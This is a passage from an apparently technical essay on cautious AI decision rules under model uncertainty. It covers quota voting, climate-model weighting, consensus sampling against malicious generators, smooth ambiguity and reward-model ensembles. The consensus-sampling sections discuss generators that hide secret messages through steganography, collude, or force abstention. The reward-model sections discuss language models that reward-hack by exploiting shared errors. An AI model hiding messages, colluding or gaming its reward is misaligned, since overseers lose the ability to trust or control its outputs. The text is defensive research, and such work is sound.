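| 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Under a two-thirds quota, shut beats half open, half open beats fully open, and fully open beats shut. This cycle does no harm if the default stays at shut, because the controller opens the gates fully and stops. But if the current position becomes the new default, the controller moves from shut to fully open, then to half open, then back to shut, and repeats. If each move subtracts 0.1 from utility, every round trip lowers utility by 0.3 under all three models. A controller that required unanimity would never start the loop, because no move it makes can lower expected utility under any model.

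The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found in 1979 exactly when a voting rule excludes cycles. A group of models is *winning* if its approval is enough to pass an action. The rule's *Nakamura number* is the smallest number of winning groups that have no model common to all of them. *Preference aggregation theory without acyclicity* (2011) generalizes his theorem. The general version implies that, for a finite set of models that each rank the options without cycles, the combined ranking is guaranteed to have no cycles if and only if there are fewer options than the Nakamura number.

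For a quota rule, the number is easy to calculate. If the quota requires *n* of *k* models, each winning group can leave out at most *k* − *n* of them. The groups have no common member only if each model is missing from at least one group, which takes at least *k*/(*k* − *n*) groups. With *m* options, including the default, the quota therefore excludes cycles only if it is above

(*m* − 1)/*m*.

Preventing cycles among three options requires a quota above two-thirds of the models, and preventing them among ten requires a quota above 90%. A nine-out-of-ten rule therefore prevents cycles with up to nine options but not with ten. When there are at least as many options as models, only unanimity guarantees that there are no cycles.

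If the controller can release any amount of water, it has infinitely many options. *Bounds for the Nakamura number* (2017) describes a result that can help if the preferences are convex, meaning that blending two acceptable options gives another acceptable option. If the Nakamura number is large enough relative to the number of quantities the controller must choose, the combined preferences are convex too.

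### Every count needs a weighting

A rule that counts models gives each of ten models a weight of one-tenth, even if the evidence supports some more than others. With infinitely many models, a share of the models is undefined until the designer chooses a *measure*, which sets how much each part of the set counts.

In the earlier example of the cube factory, let the set contain one model for each possible side length of the next cube, up to 2 metres. Suppose an action has a positive gain only if the side is longer than 1 metre. The gain is positive in half the models if the designer counts side lengths equally, and in three-quarters if the designer counts face areas equally. A two-thirds quota therefore blocks the action in the first case and permits it in the second, although the models are the same.

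Such a measure amounts to a prior. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022) make a similar point about climate models in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, writing that a collection of models should ideally sample hypotheses in proportion to our degree of belief in them. Counting the models that support an action would then estimate how much belief supports it, but existing collections rarely sample hypotheses this way.

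A designer could instead count models by posterior weight. In the earlier list of six models, A to F, suppose the action is unacceptable only under D, which has 8% of the weight. Cohen and Hutter's rule with β = 0.9 keeps A to D and requires unanimity among them, so it blocks the action. A 90% quota permits it, because the action is acceptable under models with 92% of the weight. In general, a quota of β on posterior weight permits every action that Cohen and Hutter's rule permits with the same β, and sometimes more.

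Once the designer has these weights, using them only for counting seems wasteful. Averaging uses the same weights and also accounts for the size of each loss. Smooth ambiguity, which puts second-order weights on the models, does too.

### Copies of candidates and copies of voters

Voting theorists have a well-developed account of duplication, but it concerns duplicated candidates. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) gives Nicolaus Tideman's 1987 definition. Two or more candidates are *clones* if no voter ranks any other candidate between them or tied with any of them. A voting method is *independent of clones* if removing a clone changes neither which candidates outside the clone set win nor whether some member of the clone set wins.

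For example, suppose nine models vote for their favourite action, and releasing water beats keeping the gates shut by five votes to four. Someone then adds a second release that is almost identical to the first. If three of the five votes stay with the first release and two move to the second, keeping the gates shut wins with four. *Instant-runoff voting* avoids this by eliminating the action with the fewest votes and transferring those votes to the models' next choices. The second release is eliminated, its two votes go to the first, and releasing water wins five to four again.

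Tideman found that this method, also known as the single transferable vote, was the only well-known rule he examined that passed the test, according to *Cloning in Elections* (2014). He then proposed *ranked pairs*, which considers pairs of candidates in order of their margins of victory, but the original version failed in a small fraction of cases. Zavist and Tideman fixed this in 1989, but their version no longer treats all voters alike, according to *Split Cycle* (2020), which proposes another method that passes. Most other well-studied rules based on rankings fail, according to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026).

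Some voting methods stop near-identical candidates from splitting the vote. For a cautious agent, the candidates are actions and the voters are models, so these methods would protect against near-identical actions but not against duplicated models. Elections count two people with the same opinion twice because both have a stake in the result, whereas two copies of a model are only one piece of evidence.

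Any quota between a single approval and unanimity can give a different answer when models are copied. Suppose a rule depends only on the numbers of approvals and objections, and adding copies never changes its answer. Nine approvals and one objection become nine of each when the objecting model is copied eight times. One approval and nine objections also become nine of each when the approving model is copied eight times. The rule must therefore give the same answer in both original cases, and the same argument covers any other mix of approvals and objections. So the rule must either block whenever at least one model objects, which is unanimity, or permit whenever at least one model approves. For a rule between these two to be unaffected by copies, it needs information about which models are related.

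### Families of climate models

Climate scientists have such information because they can trace shared computer code. Kuma and colleagues reconstructed the ancestry of 167 models, focusing on the code for the atmosphere, and 114 of these models belonged to the three most recent generations of the shared collection, ending with CMIP6. An earlier version of their paper reported 14 families. The published version, *Climate Model Code Genealogy* (Kuma et al., 2023), reports 12 main ones.

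Three families supplied about 70% of the model runs in CMIP6, up from 52% in CMIP5. Those three families could therefore meet a two-thirds quota of CMIP6 runs without support from any other family. Access to code partly explains the imbalance, since the largest family grew from a model with publicly available code and the second largest from one that European centres can license. Kuma and colleagues also cite an estimate by Pennell and Reichler that 24 models from an older generation were equivalent to only about eight independent ones.

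*Family weighting* gives each family the same total weight and divides it among the members. *Code weighting* starts with equal weights on the oldest ancestors and divides them as the family tree branches. The unweighted average climate sensitivity rose by 0.47°C from CMIP5 to CMIP6, but the code-weighted average rose by only 0.06°C. In its summary of the research, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) attributes the unweighted rise mainly to six models descended from one British model and a similar number from the largest family. Ancestry weighting thus reduces the influence of many "hot" models without using their predictions.

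Related models don't always agree, however. All six models in the British family have above-average sensitivity, but the two largest families contain both high and low values, partly because each centre adjusts the shared code to work with its other components. Counting such a family as one model discards real disagreement.

Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, instead compare what the models produce. The weight of model *i*, before rescaling, is

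exp(−(*D*ᵢ/σ_D)²) / (1 + Σ exp(−(*S*ᵢⱼ/σ_S)²)).

Here *D*ᵢ is the model's distance from the observations, *S*ᵢⱼ is its distance from model *j*, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how small these distances must be to count as close. An exact copy of an otherwise isolated model adds 1 to the denominator, so the model and its copy each get half the original weight.

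They tested this by entering a second run of an existing model as if it were a new model. For MIROC6, a Japanese model with no close relatives, the original's weight fell by almost half and no other model's weight changed. For MPI-ESM1-2-HR, a German model with many relatives, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, and the weights of several other models also changed. Most of these models shared components with MPI-ESM1-2-HR, though one had no obvious connection to it. The method seems to handle duplicates well when their similarity shows up in the measurements.

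In the reservoir example, this kind of weighting cancels the effect of copying the tenth model, since the original and the copy each count half. The result is harder to defend if the tenth model is a contrived copy of the first. Their past predictions are identical, so a distance based on past output gives each half a vote, and the approving share rises to 8.5 out of 9, or 94%. A model that correctly predicted a crack would also lose half its vote if it matched the first model on past data.

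Measuring similarity by tonight's predictions has the opposite effect. The nine ordinary models all predict the same gain, so they share one vote and the tenth model has the other. The release has 50% support and fails. A designer must therefore decide which similarities count as duplication, and that choice can determine whether the agent acts. Kuma and colleagues warn that models may produce similar output only because independent teams have converged on the truth, and that weighting by diversity can give outliers too much influence.

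### Consensus sampling

Suppose a user has several AI systems that generate text or images, called *generators*, and suspects that some are malicious without knowing which. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a related way to combine them so that a minority can't greatly increase the risk of an unsafe output. It mainly addresses harm that inspection can't detect, such as *steganography*, the hiding of a secret message in an ordinary-looking text or image.

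Let *k* be the number of generators and *s* the number the user assumes are safe. Each generator assigns a probability to every possible output for the user's prompt. The algorithm works as follows.

1. Pick one of the *k* generators at random and draw an output from it.
2. Find the probability that each of the *k* generators gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the average of the *s* smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all *k*.
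4. If the output fails, try again, up to *R* rounds in total. If every round fails, abstain.

With three generators and *s* = 2, an output always passes if all three give it a probability of 2%. If one generator gives it 50% and the other two give it 0.1% each, it passes only about 0.6% of the time. An output that only one generator could have produced never passes.

The risk bound follows from a cancellation. In any one round, the chance of drawing an output is its average probability over all *k* generators. Multiplying this by the chance of acceptance leaves the average of the *s* smallest probabilities. This can't exceed the average over any chosen group of *s* generators, including the safest *s*. Adding up all the unsafe outputs, and then all the rounds, gives

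risk ≤ *R* × (average risk of the safest *s* generators).

If the two safest generators each have a one-in-a-million chance of an unsafe output and *R* is 10, the combined risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the third one does. The user doesn't need to define "unsafe", because the bound holds for every possible set of outputs. But it applies to one prompt at a time, so a thousand prompts could bring the total risk to 1%.

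A quota rule ignores a dissenting minority, whereas this procedure limits how much the minority can matter in terms of probability. It also rejects any good work that only one brilliant generator could produce, since that generator might be the malicious one. Kalai and colleagues accept this drawback and cite a random-number generator that looked like the best design when a US agency made it a standard, but turned out to contain a backdoor.

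### Overlap, and how one generator can force abstention

Let *Z* be the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the *s* smallest probabilities that the generators give to that output. Each round succeeds with probability *Z*, so the algorithm abstains with probability (1 − *Z*)^*R*. *Z* is large only if the generators give substantial probability to the same outputs. The *overlap* of two generators is the sum, over all outputs, of the smaller of their two probabilities. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have no outputs in common.

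If two of three generators are safe and overlap by 0.2, the chance of abstaining after *R* rounds is at most 0.9^*R*. This bound is 35% for ten rounds and 0.5% for fifty, but fifty rounds also raise the risk bound to fifty times the safe generators' average risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no method can have a lower worst-case risk multiplier without abstaining more often.

At *s* = 1, acceptance depends only on the smallest probability that any generator assigns to an output. One malicious generator can therefore block every answer by putting all its probability on a string of nonsense that the others never produce. The smallest probability is then zero for every sensible output, because of the malicious generator, and zero for the nonsense, because of the others. The risk bound still holds, since abstaining counts as safe. When *R* = 1, the *s* = 1 rule is the one that Cohen and colleagues'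 imitator uses, except that the imitator asks its demonstrator for help instead of abstaining.

An output can pass only if at least *k* − *s* + 1 generators give it some probability. At most *k* − *s* generators are malicious, so at least one of those supporting the output must be safe. If more than half the generators are safe, there are enough of them to provide this support even if the malicious ones withhold theirs. If half or more are malicious, they can force abstention in the same way as before.

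Overlap is the main practical difficulty. Even language models trained the same way can overlap very little, because small differences in wording accumulate over a long text. Overlap is easier to achieve for yes-or-no questions or tightly specified answers such as chemical formulas. Kalai and colleagues suggest having a small, trusted generator write the answer while larger ones supply hints or check the result, but they leave this mostly to future work.

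Copies would provide plenty of overlap, but they would also fail together. If two of three generators are copies of one malicious system, the two safest include one of those copies, and the risk bound may be useless. Generators with different names may not be independent either. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) finds that models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, form families whose members have more similar metadata than random pairs do. An attacker would have to plant a backdoor in more than *k* − *s* generators, which is much easier if many of them descend from one source.

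### Two experiments

Kalai and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 64-bit strings, with two safe generators and one malicious one. One safe generator chose each bit by a fair coin toss, while the other produced ones 52% of the time. The malicious generator fixed up to 16 bits to spell out a secret. They ran 20,000 trials for each setting. The algorithm hardly suppressed a one-bit secret, because ordinary strings contain it half the time by chance. It suppressed longer secrets much more strongly. Running more rounds reduced abstention.

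The second experiment used images from the open model Janus-Pro-7B. For each of 30 prompts, one of three generators hid a fictitious 20-digit card number in its images. These images looked ordinary, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them. A generator chosen at random would produce such an image a third of the time.

| Rounds | Abstained | Returned an image with a hidden number |
| --- | --- | --- |
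| 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 0% |
| 3 | 10% | 0% |
| 4 | 0% | 0% |

The paper acknowledges that this was an easy case. Both safe generators used the same underlying model, so they overlapped completely. The malicious generator gave a probability of 1 to its own image and zero to everything else, which makes *Z* one half and the expected abstention rates 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25%. The results are consistent with these rates, given the small sample of 30 prompts. The experiment confirms that the algorithm works as designed, but provides little evidence about separately trained generators or a subtler attacker.

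### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) argues that frequent abstention makes the method impractical for tasks such as medical diagnosis. Its *reliable consensus sampling* runs the same *R* rounds but records the rejected outputs. If every round fails, it takes up to *s* rejected outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities. For each of these, it adds up the *k* − *s* largest probabilities the generators gave it, and returns the output with the highest total.

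The risk bound gains a second term:

risk ≤ *R* × (average risk of the safest *s*) + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × (chance that the final step returns an unsafe output).

The paper treats the new term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially with *R*, but for the term to be negligible there must be a reasonable amount of overlap. If *Z* is 0.01 and *R* is 10, the first factor is still 90%. The original safety bound needed no overlap, because without it the agent only abstained.

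The new algorithm can be less safe than picking a generator at random. Suppose two safe generators have no outputs in common, and a malicious one always produces the same unsafe output. With *s* = 2 and two rounds, the original algorithm always abstains. The new one keeps both rejected outputs and returns whichever has the highest probability under any single generator, which is the unsafe output whenever it appears. The user therefore gets the unsafe output with probability 5/9, compared with 1/3 for a generator picked at random.

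The reported results, averaged over many settings with simulated malicious generators, are much better than this. The "safe rate" is the share of runs that return an answer from a safe generator, so abstaining lowers it. The last column gives the share of runs that neither abstained nor returned a safe generator's answer, so those answers must have come from malicious generators.

| Setting and method | Safe rate | Abstained | Answer from a malicious generator |
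| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious minority, original | 20% | 72% | 8% |
| Malicious minority, new version | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Collusion, original | 1% | 83% | 16% |
| Collusion, new version | 68% | 0% | 32% |

The paper describes the gain as a fivefold increase in safety. Among runs that produced an answer, the safe share rose from 72% to 83% with a malicious minority and from about 9% to 68% under collusion. But the share of all runs that returned an answer from a malicious generator roughly doubled in both settings. The new version could be better where giving no answer is dangerous, as in the flooding reservoir example. For an agent with a safe default, the original's abstentions are usually worth keeping.

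The paper also proposes that if someone later finds that an answer was unsafe, the system should identify the generator that gave it the highest probability and exclude that generator from similar tasks. In the experiments, about 90% of the generators identified this way were malicious. This method requires someone to recognise the harm afterwards, which is difficult for hidden messages and too late to prevent a disaster such as a burst dam.

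## Smooth ambiguity and alpha-maxmin

A quota counts how many models predict a loss from an action but ignores the size of those losses. Two rules from economics account for the size of gains and losses. *Smooth ambiguity* averages over the models but gives bad results extra weight, while *alpha-maxmin* takes a weighted average of the worst and best results. Both score every option, so the agent can rank any two. Under either rule, a single model that predicts a loss no longer automatically blocks an action, but under alpha-maxmin, one model that predicts an absurdly large gain can lead the agent to approve a dangerous action.

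### Averaging with extra weight on bad results

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, published in its final form in 2005, set out the smooth rule. The agent places *second-order weights* on the models, which are probabilities that each model is the right one. It calculates an option's expected utility under each model, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages:

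score = *w*₁·φ(EU₁) + … + *w*ₖ·φ(EUₖ).

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ is concave, each extra unit of expected utility adds less to the score than the one before, so a good result under one model doesn't fully make up for an equally bad result under another. Klibanoff and colleagues call this *ambiguity aversion*. They illustrate it with someone who guesses that an expert has a 20% chance of being the best informed, and treats that guess more cautiously than a 20% chance in a lottery.

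They also show which functions keep the agent's attitude constant, in the sense that adding the same utility to every outcome of two options never changes their ranking. Apart from the straight line, only exponential functions do this. For an averse agent, φ(*x*) = −e^(−*ax*)/*a*, where *a* is a positive number that measures the aversion. (In this section, *a* is neither an action nor an error rate.) Converted back into units of utility, the score is

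−(1/*a*)·log(*w*₁·e^(−*a*·EU₁) + … + *w*ₖ·e^(−*a*·EUₖ)).

In the reservoir example, suppose the default is worth 0 under every model, the tenth model has a weight of one in a million, and the remaining weight is divided among the other nine.

| Aversion *a* | Score of the release | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (plain averaging) | 0.999 | release |
| 0.005 | 0.97 | release |
| 0.01 | −1.2 | keep shut |
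| 0.02 | −309 | keep shut |
| 0.1 | −862 | keep shut |
| 1 | −986 | keep shut |
| No limit (maxmin) | −1,000 | keep shut |

The decision changes at about *a* = 0.0091. As *a* grows, the score approaches the worst expected utility among the models with positive weight, however small those weights are. Klibanoff and colleagues prove a general version of this result, so smooth ambiguity ranges from averaging to maxmin.

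The value of *a* depends on the units of utility. A designer who doubles all the utilities has to halve *a* to get the same decisions, so they can't copy a value from another application without matching the units.

### How much influence a small weight leaves

The next table gives the largest loss a single model can predict without blocking an action, if every other model predicts a gain of 1.

| Weight of the objecting model | Averaging | *a* = 0.001 | *a* = 0.01 |
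| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 692 | 239 |
| 1 in a million | about a million | 6,908 | 921 |
| 1 in a billion | about a billion | 13,815 | 1,611 |

Under averaging, halving a model's weight roughly doubles the loss it must predict to block the action. Under smooth ambiguity with *a* = 0.01, halving a small weight adds only about 69 to that loss. A prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit of complexity is therefore much less effective under smooth ambiguity at stopping contrived models from blocking actions. The designer can still stop them by limiting how bad an outcome can be.

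In return, the rule limits the harm from a mistake. Suppose the true model has weight *w* and predicts an expected loss of *L* from an action that passes. The weighted sum inside the logarithm is then at most 1, so the true model's term, *w*·e^(*aL*), is also at most 1, and *L* is at most log(1/*w*)/*a*. With a weight of 1 in 1,000 and *a* = 0.01, the expected loss is at most 691, however large a gain the other models predict. Averaging gives no such limit, because a large enough gain under another model can outweigh any loss.

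### Alpha-maxmin and the contrived optimist

Alpha-maxmin, which goes back to Leonid Hurwicz in 1951, needs no weights on the models. It uses one number, α, between 0 and 1:

score = α·(lowest expected utility) + (1 − α)·(highest expected utility).

At α = 1 this is maxmin, and at α = 0 the agent considers only the best case. For the reservoir, the release scores −1,000α + (1 − α), so the agent opens the gates only if α, the weight on the worst case, is at most 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

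If we add a *contrived optimist*, a contrived model that predicts a gain of a million from tonight's release, the score becomes −1,000α + 1,000,000(1 − α). The release then passes for any α up to about 0.999, although the evidence about the dam hasn't changed. It would pass even if the nine ordinary models also predicted a burst, because the score depends only on the two extreme models.

Adding a contrived model can only block actions under a unanimity rule, but under alpha-maxmin it can also permit them, and a contrived optimistic model is as easy to write as a pessimistic one. For any α below 1, a large enough predicted gain outweighs a given loss. The designer can limit this effect by capping predicted gains at *G*. If the true model is in the set, the true expected loss from any permitted action is then at most *G*·(1 − α)/α. With α = 0.999 and *G* = 1,000, that limit is about 1, but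 such a high α also lets a single pessimistic model block nearly as many actions as it could under unanimity.

Smooth ambiguity with the exponential φ is much harder to manipulate in this way, because φ never rises above zero however large the gain. With *a* = 0.01 and one chance in a million of a burst, an optimistic model would need about 1.2% of the total weight to get the release approved, even if it predicted an infinite gain. Plain averaging has no such protection. If the burst had a weight of 1%, an optimistic model predicting a gain of a million could reverse the decision with a weight of about nine in a million.

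One reason to use a rule that considers the best case is that it describes people better. Hill notes that people tend to avoid an urn of unknown composition when it holds two colours but to prefer it when it holds ten. If the unknown urn's chance of a given colour could be anything from 0 to 1, alpha-maxmin values a bet on that colour at 1 − α, compared with 0.5 for a known two-colour urn and 0.1 for a known ten-colour urn. Any α between 0.5 and 0.9 produces both preferences. This seems a good reason to use the rule in psychology, but not to build it into a controller for a dam.

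### From unanimity to a complete ranking

Both rules respect unanimity. If an action's gain is at least zero under every model, its smooth score, worst case and best case are all at least as high as the default's. The rules differ from unanimity only where the models disagree.

Gilboa and colleagues explain this relationship through two kinds of rationality. A choice is *objectively rational* if the agent can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others can't convince the agent that it is wrong. Unanimity represents the first kind, and it leaves many pairs of options unranked because the agent often can't convince others that either option is better. A complete ranking represents the second kind and applies when the agent must choose anyway.

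They use a small example to explain why the two kinds obey different axioms. An agent knows nothing about which of two states will occur. One bet pays in the first state and another in the second. If forced to rank the bets, the agent might call them equal. But a half-and-half mixture removes the uncertainty by paying the same in both states, so the agent may reasonably prefer it to either bet. Those rankings violate independence, which unanimity satisfies.

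Caution is the axiom that turns the unanimity ranking into maxmin. Gilboa and colleagues call it much more demanding than Consistency, which only requires the agent to respect unanimous rankings. If designers drop Caution, the agent can use a smaller set of models for forced choices than for unanimous rankings. If they also require independence, the smaller set contains only one distribution, and the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility.

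*Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU* (Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq, 2020) replaces Caution with a weaker condition: an agent forced to choose must favour an option that is *more secure* and has *more potential* than the other. An option is more secure if it unanimously beats every sure outcome that the other does, which means that its worst case over the set is at least as high. It has more potential if every sure outcome that unanimously beats it also unanimously beats the other, which means that its best case is at least as high. Together with the usual conditions on each ranking, the new condition is equivalent to alpha-maxmin over the same set that the unanimity rule uses.

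Their result also fixes a problem with interpreting α, which is that different pairs of α and a set of models can produce exactly the same forced choices. In an example with three states, Frick and colleagues describe one agent with α = 3/4 and a wide set, and another with α = 1 and a narrower set. Before any news, both value a bet that pays 1 in the first state at 1/3, and they agree on every other choice. If they then learn that the third state is impossible and update each model by Bayes' rule, the first agent values the bet at 0.44 and the second at 0.5. Someone who observed only their earlier choices could not have predicted this difference. An observer who also knows which choices each agent considers beyond dispute can identify the set, and then use the forced choices to identify α. The problem affects anyone trying to infer an agent's caution from its behaviour, but not a designer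 who specifies the set and α directly.

### Objections to the two rules

The most obvious objection to alpha-maxmin is that it considers only the best and worst values across the models. Suppose one release gains 1 under nine models and loses 1,000 under the tenth, while another loses 1,000 under nine and gains 1 under the tenth. Alpha-maxmin gives them the same score at every α. Its defenders can reply that this follows from having no weights on the models, since counting nine against one already treats the models as equally credible. That reply is consistent, but an agent that scores these two releases equally ignores information that most designers would have.

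Smooth ambiguity distinguishes them but requires second-order weights. Many people adopt sets of models because they don't trust themselves to choose such weights. Supporters answer that the weights can be rough, because φ makes the agent cautious about them. The table above partly supports this, since at *a* = 0.01 the loss needed to block an action changes by less than a factor of two when a tiny weight is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

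Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, challenges the claim that the smooth rule separates what an agent believes (the weights) from its attitude to ambiguity (φ). In the paper's example, an urn holds one red ball and two others, either both blue, both green or one of each. A draw from a second urn decided which. That urn also has three balls, one labelled *r* and the others each labelled *b* or *g* in unknown proportions. People who dislike ambiguity prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but prefer "blue or green" to "red or green". Epstein expects the same pattern for bets on the label drawn from the second urn, about which people know even less. But the smooth rule can't produce the pattern for those bets, because it gives each composition of the first urn an ordinary probability.

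Epstein then supposes that the second urn has 30 balls labelled *r* and 60 labelled *b* or *g*, and that the agent learns there are at least 20 labelled *b* and at least 20 labelled *g*. This should make a bet on blue more attractive. But by symmetry the weights on the three labels stay equal, so only a change in φ could explain the change in behaviour. If so, researchers can't measure an agent's φ in one setting and use it in another.

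Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's models leave out the relevant uncertainty. In their version the second urn has six balls, two of them labelled *r*, so the other four can be labelled in five ways. With one model for each, the rule produces the expected preferences for both urns, with stronger preferences for the second. Learning that the urn contains at least one *b* and one *g* removes the two extreme models, which changes the weights but not φ. Epstein had anticipated such a reply and objected that it makes the theory impossible to refute when the second urn exists only in the agent's mind. Klibanoff and colleagues answer that experimenters can still test it with physical urns.

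The reply seems convincing for urns, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as a separate model. Suppose a single reservoir model puts the chance of a burst at one in a million. The release then has a gain of 0.999 and passes at any *a*. If the designer instead lists a separate model in which the dam is certain to burst, with a weight of one in a million, the overall chance of a burst is the same, but the release fails at *a* = 0.01.

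Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the smooth rule a newer foundation based on preferences between ordinary options, so it doesn't need bets on which model is true. They also study a special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true model. If a contrived model differs from a good one only in its predictions about an untried action, data can distinguish the two, as this case requires, only if someone eventually tries the action.

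### Ensembles of reward models

Developers of language models face a practical version of this choice. A *reward model* is a network trained on people's preferences to score a language model's responses. When developers train the language model to get high scores, it often produces responses that score well without being good. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. One defence is to train several reward models and combine their scores.

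Coste and colleagues (2023) compared three ways of doing this: the mean, the worst score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. According to *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026), they found less reward hacking under the two pessimistic rules. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles help, but that all the members can share a fault. They also found that taking the worst score can work less well than taking the mean when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

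Hahami and colleagues show that the three rules are closely related. They start from an adversary who can make the reward distribution worse but pays a relative-entropy cost for doing so. The resulting score is the exponential smooth score given above, with *a* equal to 1 divided by the price of distorting the distribution. The mean and the worst score are its two limits. The variance penalty is an approximation:

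mean − (*a*/2)·variance.

The approximation is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution, but it can be badly wrong otherwise. With ten equally weighted reservoir models and *a* = 0.1, the exact score of the release is −977, but the approximation gives about −4,600, far below even the worst model's prediction. Hahami and colleagues point out the same fault in an ensemble where eight members give a high score and two give a low one.

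The variance penalty can even make the agent reject an action for which every model predicts a gain. If nine models predict a gain of 1 and the tenth predicts 101, the mean is 11 and the variance is 900, so the score at *a* = 0.1 is −34. A designer who wants a complete ranking that respects unanimity should use the exact formula. Hahami and colleagues nonetheless recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula when *a* is large. But variance estimates are also unreliable, with a typical error of about 71% for five reward models.

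*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports training ten reward models on the same data and comparing their scores for identical responses. The variance ranged from 3 to 14, with a mean above 4. But the ten models were small scoring layers on top of one shared network, with 20,480 trainable parameters in total, so their disagreement would not reveal faults in that network.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tests how cautious the score should be. It scores *N* candidate responses using a single reward model and a penalty for unfamiliar responses, then picks the best. Putting roughly 60% to 80% of the weight on the penalty beat either the reward or the penalty alone for most values of *N*. The reward alone did much worse as *N* grew. This supports intermediate caution, though the penalty measures unfamiliarity rather than disagreement between models.

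*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that a language model trained to raise an ensemble's mean score soon finds responses that some members, but not all, wrongly score highly. It also reports that more conservative training on fixed data made reward hacking worse when training later continued with new responses. Developers still use the worst score as well. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) builds it into a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model.

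Theory gives conflicting impressions of how far a larger ensemble helps. A theorem in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) says that training on the mean of *n* reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. This requires the models' errors to cancel out on average. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, study what happens when they don't. If any two of *J* models have errors with correlation ρ, the ensemble is worth only

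*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)·ρ)

independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than 2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can detect a shared error from the scores alone. If every model overrates a response by the same amount, the scores are identical to those for a response that is that much better. Taking the worst score or penalising disagreement doesn't help, because the models don't disagree. Searching through more responses makes the problem worse, though slowly. Their bound on how much the chosen response's score overstates its quality doubles, apart from a fixed offset, when the search grows from 10 candidates to 10,000. The remedy is an outside check on quality, preferably one that works differently from the reward models, such as a program that verifies answers.

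### What the agent gives up by always having an answer

An agent that requires unanimity can find that an action is at least as good as the default under every model, worse under every model, or at least as good under some and worse under others. A complete ranking merges the third finding into the other two. Gilboa and Marinacci criticise the single-prior approach because it doesn't allow an agent to say "I don't know", and the final output of a smooth or alpha-maxmin agent has the same limitation. An operator who sees only that the release scored above the default can't tell whether it was at least as good under every model or whether one model predicted a burst. The agent also loses disagreement among the models as a natural signal to wait for an inspection or ask a person.

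The default also loses its special protection, because aversion to ambiguity makes an agent favour options whose value is certain, and the default isn't always one of them. In the earlier example, the default is worth 10 under one model and 0 under another, while the action is worth 4 under both. With equal weights, an averaging agent keeps the default, which is worth 5 on average. A smooth agent with *a* above about 0.082 switches to the action, as does an alpha-maxmin agent with α above 0.6. If the first model is true, they lose 6 by switching.

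A designer can avoid this by applying the exponential formula to the gains instead of scoring the two options separately. The gains here are −6 and 4, so the action fails at every *a*. The limit on losses, log(1/*w*)/*a*, holds even when the default's value varies between models. This version doesn't rank every pair of options, because a change and its reverse can both fail. It can't make the agent cycle through options, because any change that passes has a positive average gain unless the gain is zero under every model.

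A complete ranking is most useful when doing nothing is dangerous. In the flooding reservoir, keeping the gates shut is worth −500, while a release is worth 0 under nine models but −1,000 under the tenth, so unanimity blocks the release. Alpha-maxmin permits it if α is at most 0.5, and smooth ambiguity permits it up to *a* = 0.028 if the tenth model has a weight of one in a million. The controller could follow unanimity while it can wait and a complete ranking when it can't, as in the design suggested by Kopylov's axioms. The designer would then have to make sure that the controller can neither create such emergencies nor decide for itself when one has begun.

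## What is guaranteed when the true environment is outside the set

Most of the guarantees so far depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is one of the agent's models. This assumption is almost certainly false for the reservoir controller, because a real river is more complicated than any model of it. Unanimity can still protect an agent whose models are all wrong if their errors don't affect the decision, but updating on data can remove the models that provided this protection.

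### The convex hull and the sign of the gain

If the true environment lies anywhere in the convex hull of the plausible set, every action the rule permits has a true gain of at least zero, by the convex-hull fact from the first section. Suppose one model gives a coin a 0.4 probability of heads and another gives it 0.9, while the true probability is 0.6. Both models are wrong, but the truth is a mixture of three parts of the first to two parts of the second, so any bet with a positive expected gain under both models also has a positive expected gain under the true probability.

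The sharper version of that fact implies that no larger region gives this guarantee for every conceivable action, but the actions for which it fails may all be unavailable. For any particular action, the true gain only needs to have the same sign as the gain under the models. Suppose the nine ordinary reservoir models assign zero probability to a burst, while the true probability is 1 in 10,000. The truth is outside their hull, but the true gain from the release is still about 0.9.

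George Box wrote in 1976 that since all models are wrong, a scientist "must be alert to what is importantly wrong" (quoted in Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025, *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*). For an agent that requires unanimity, an error is important if it changes the sign of a gain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* suggests, as an open problem, deriving bounds from partial theories, which describe what could go wrong without explaining everything else. A designer would then not need one model that is right about the whole world.

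### Near misses

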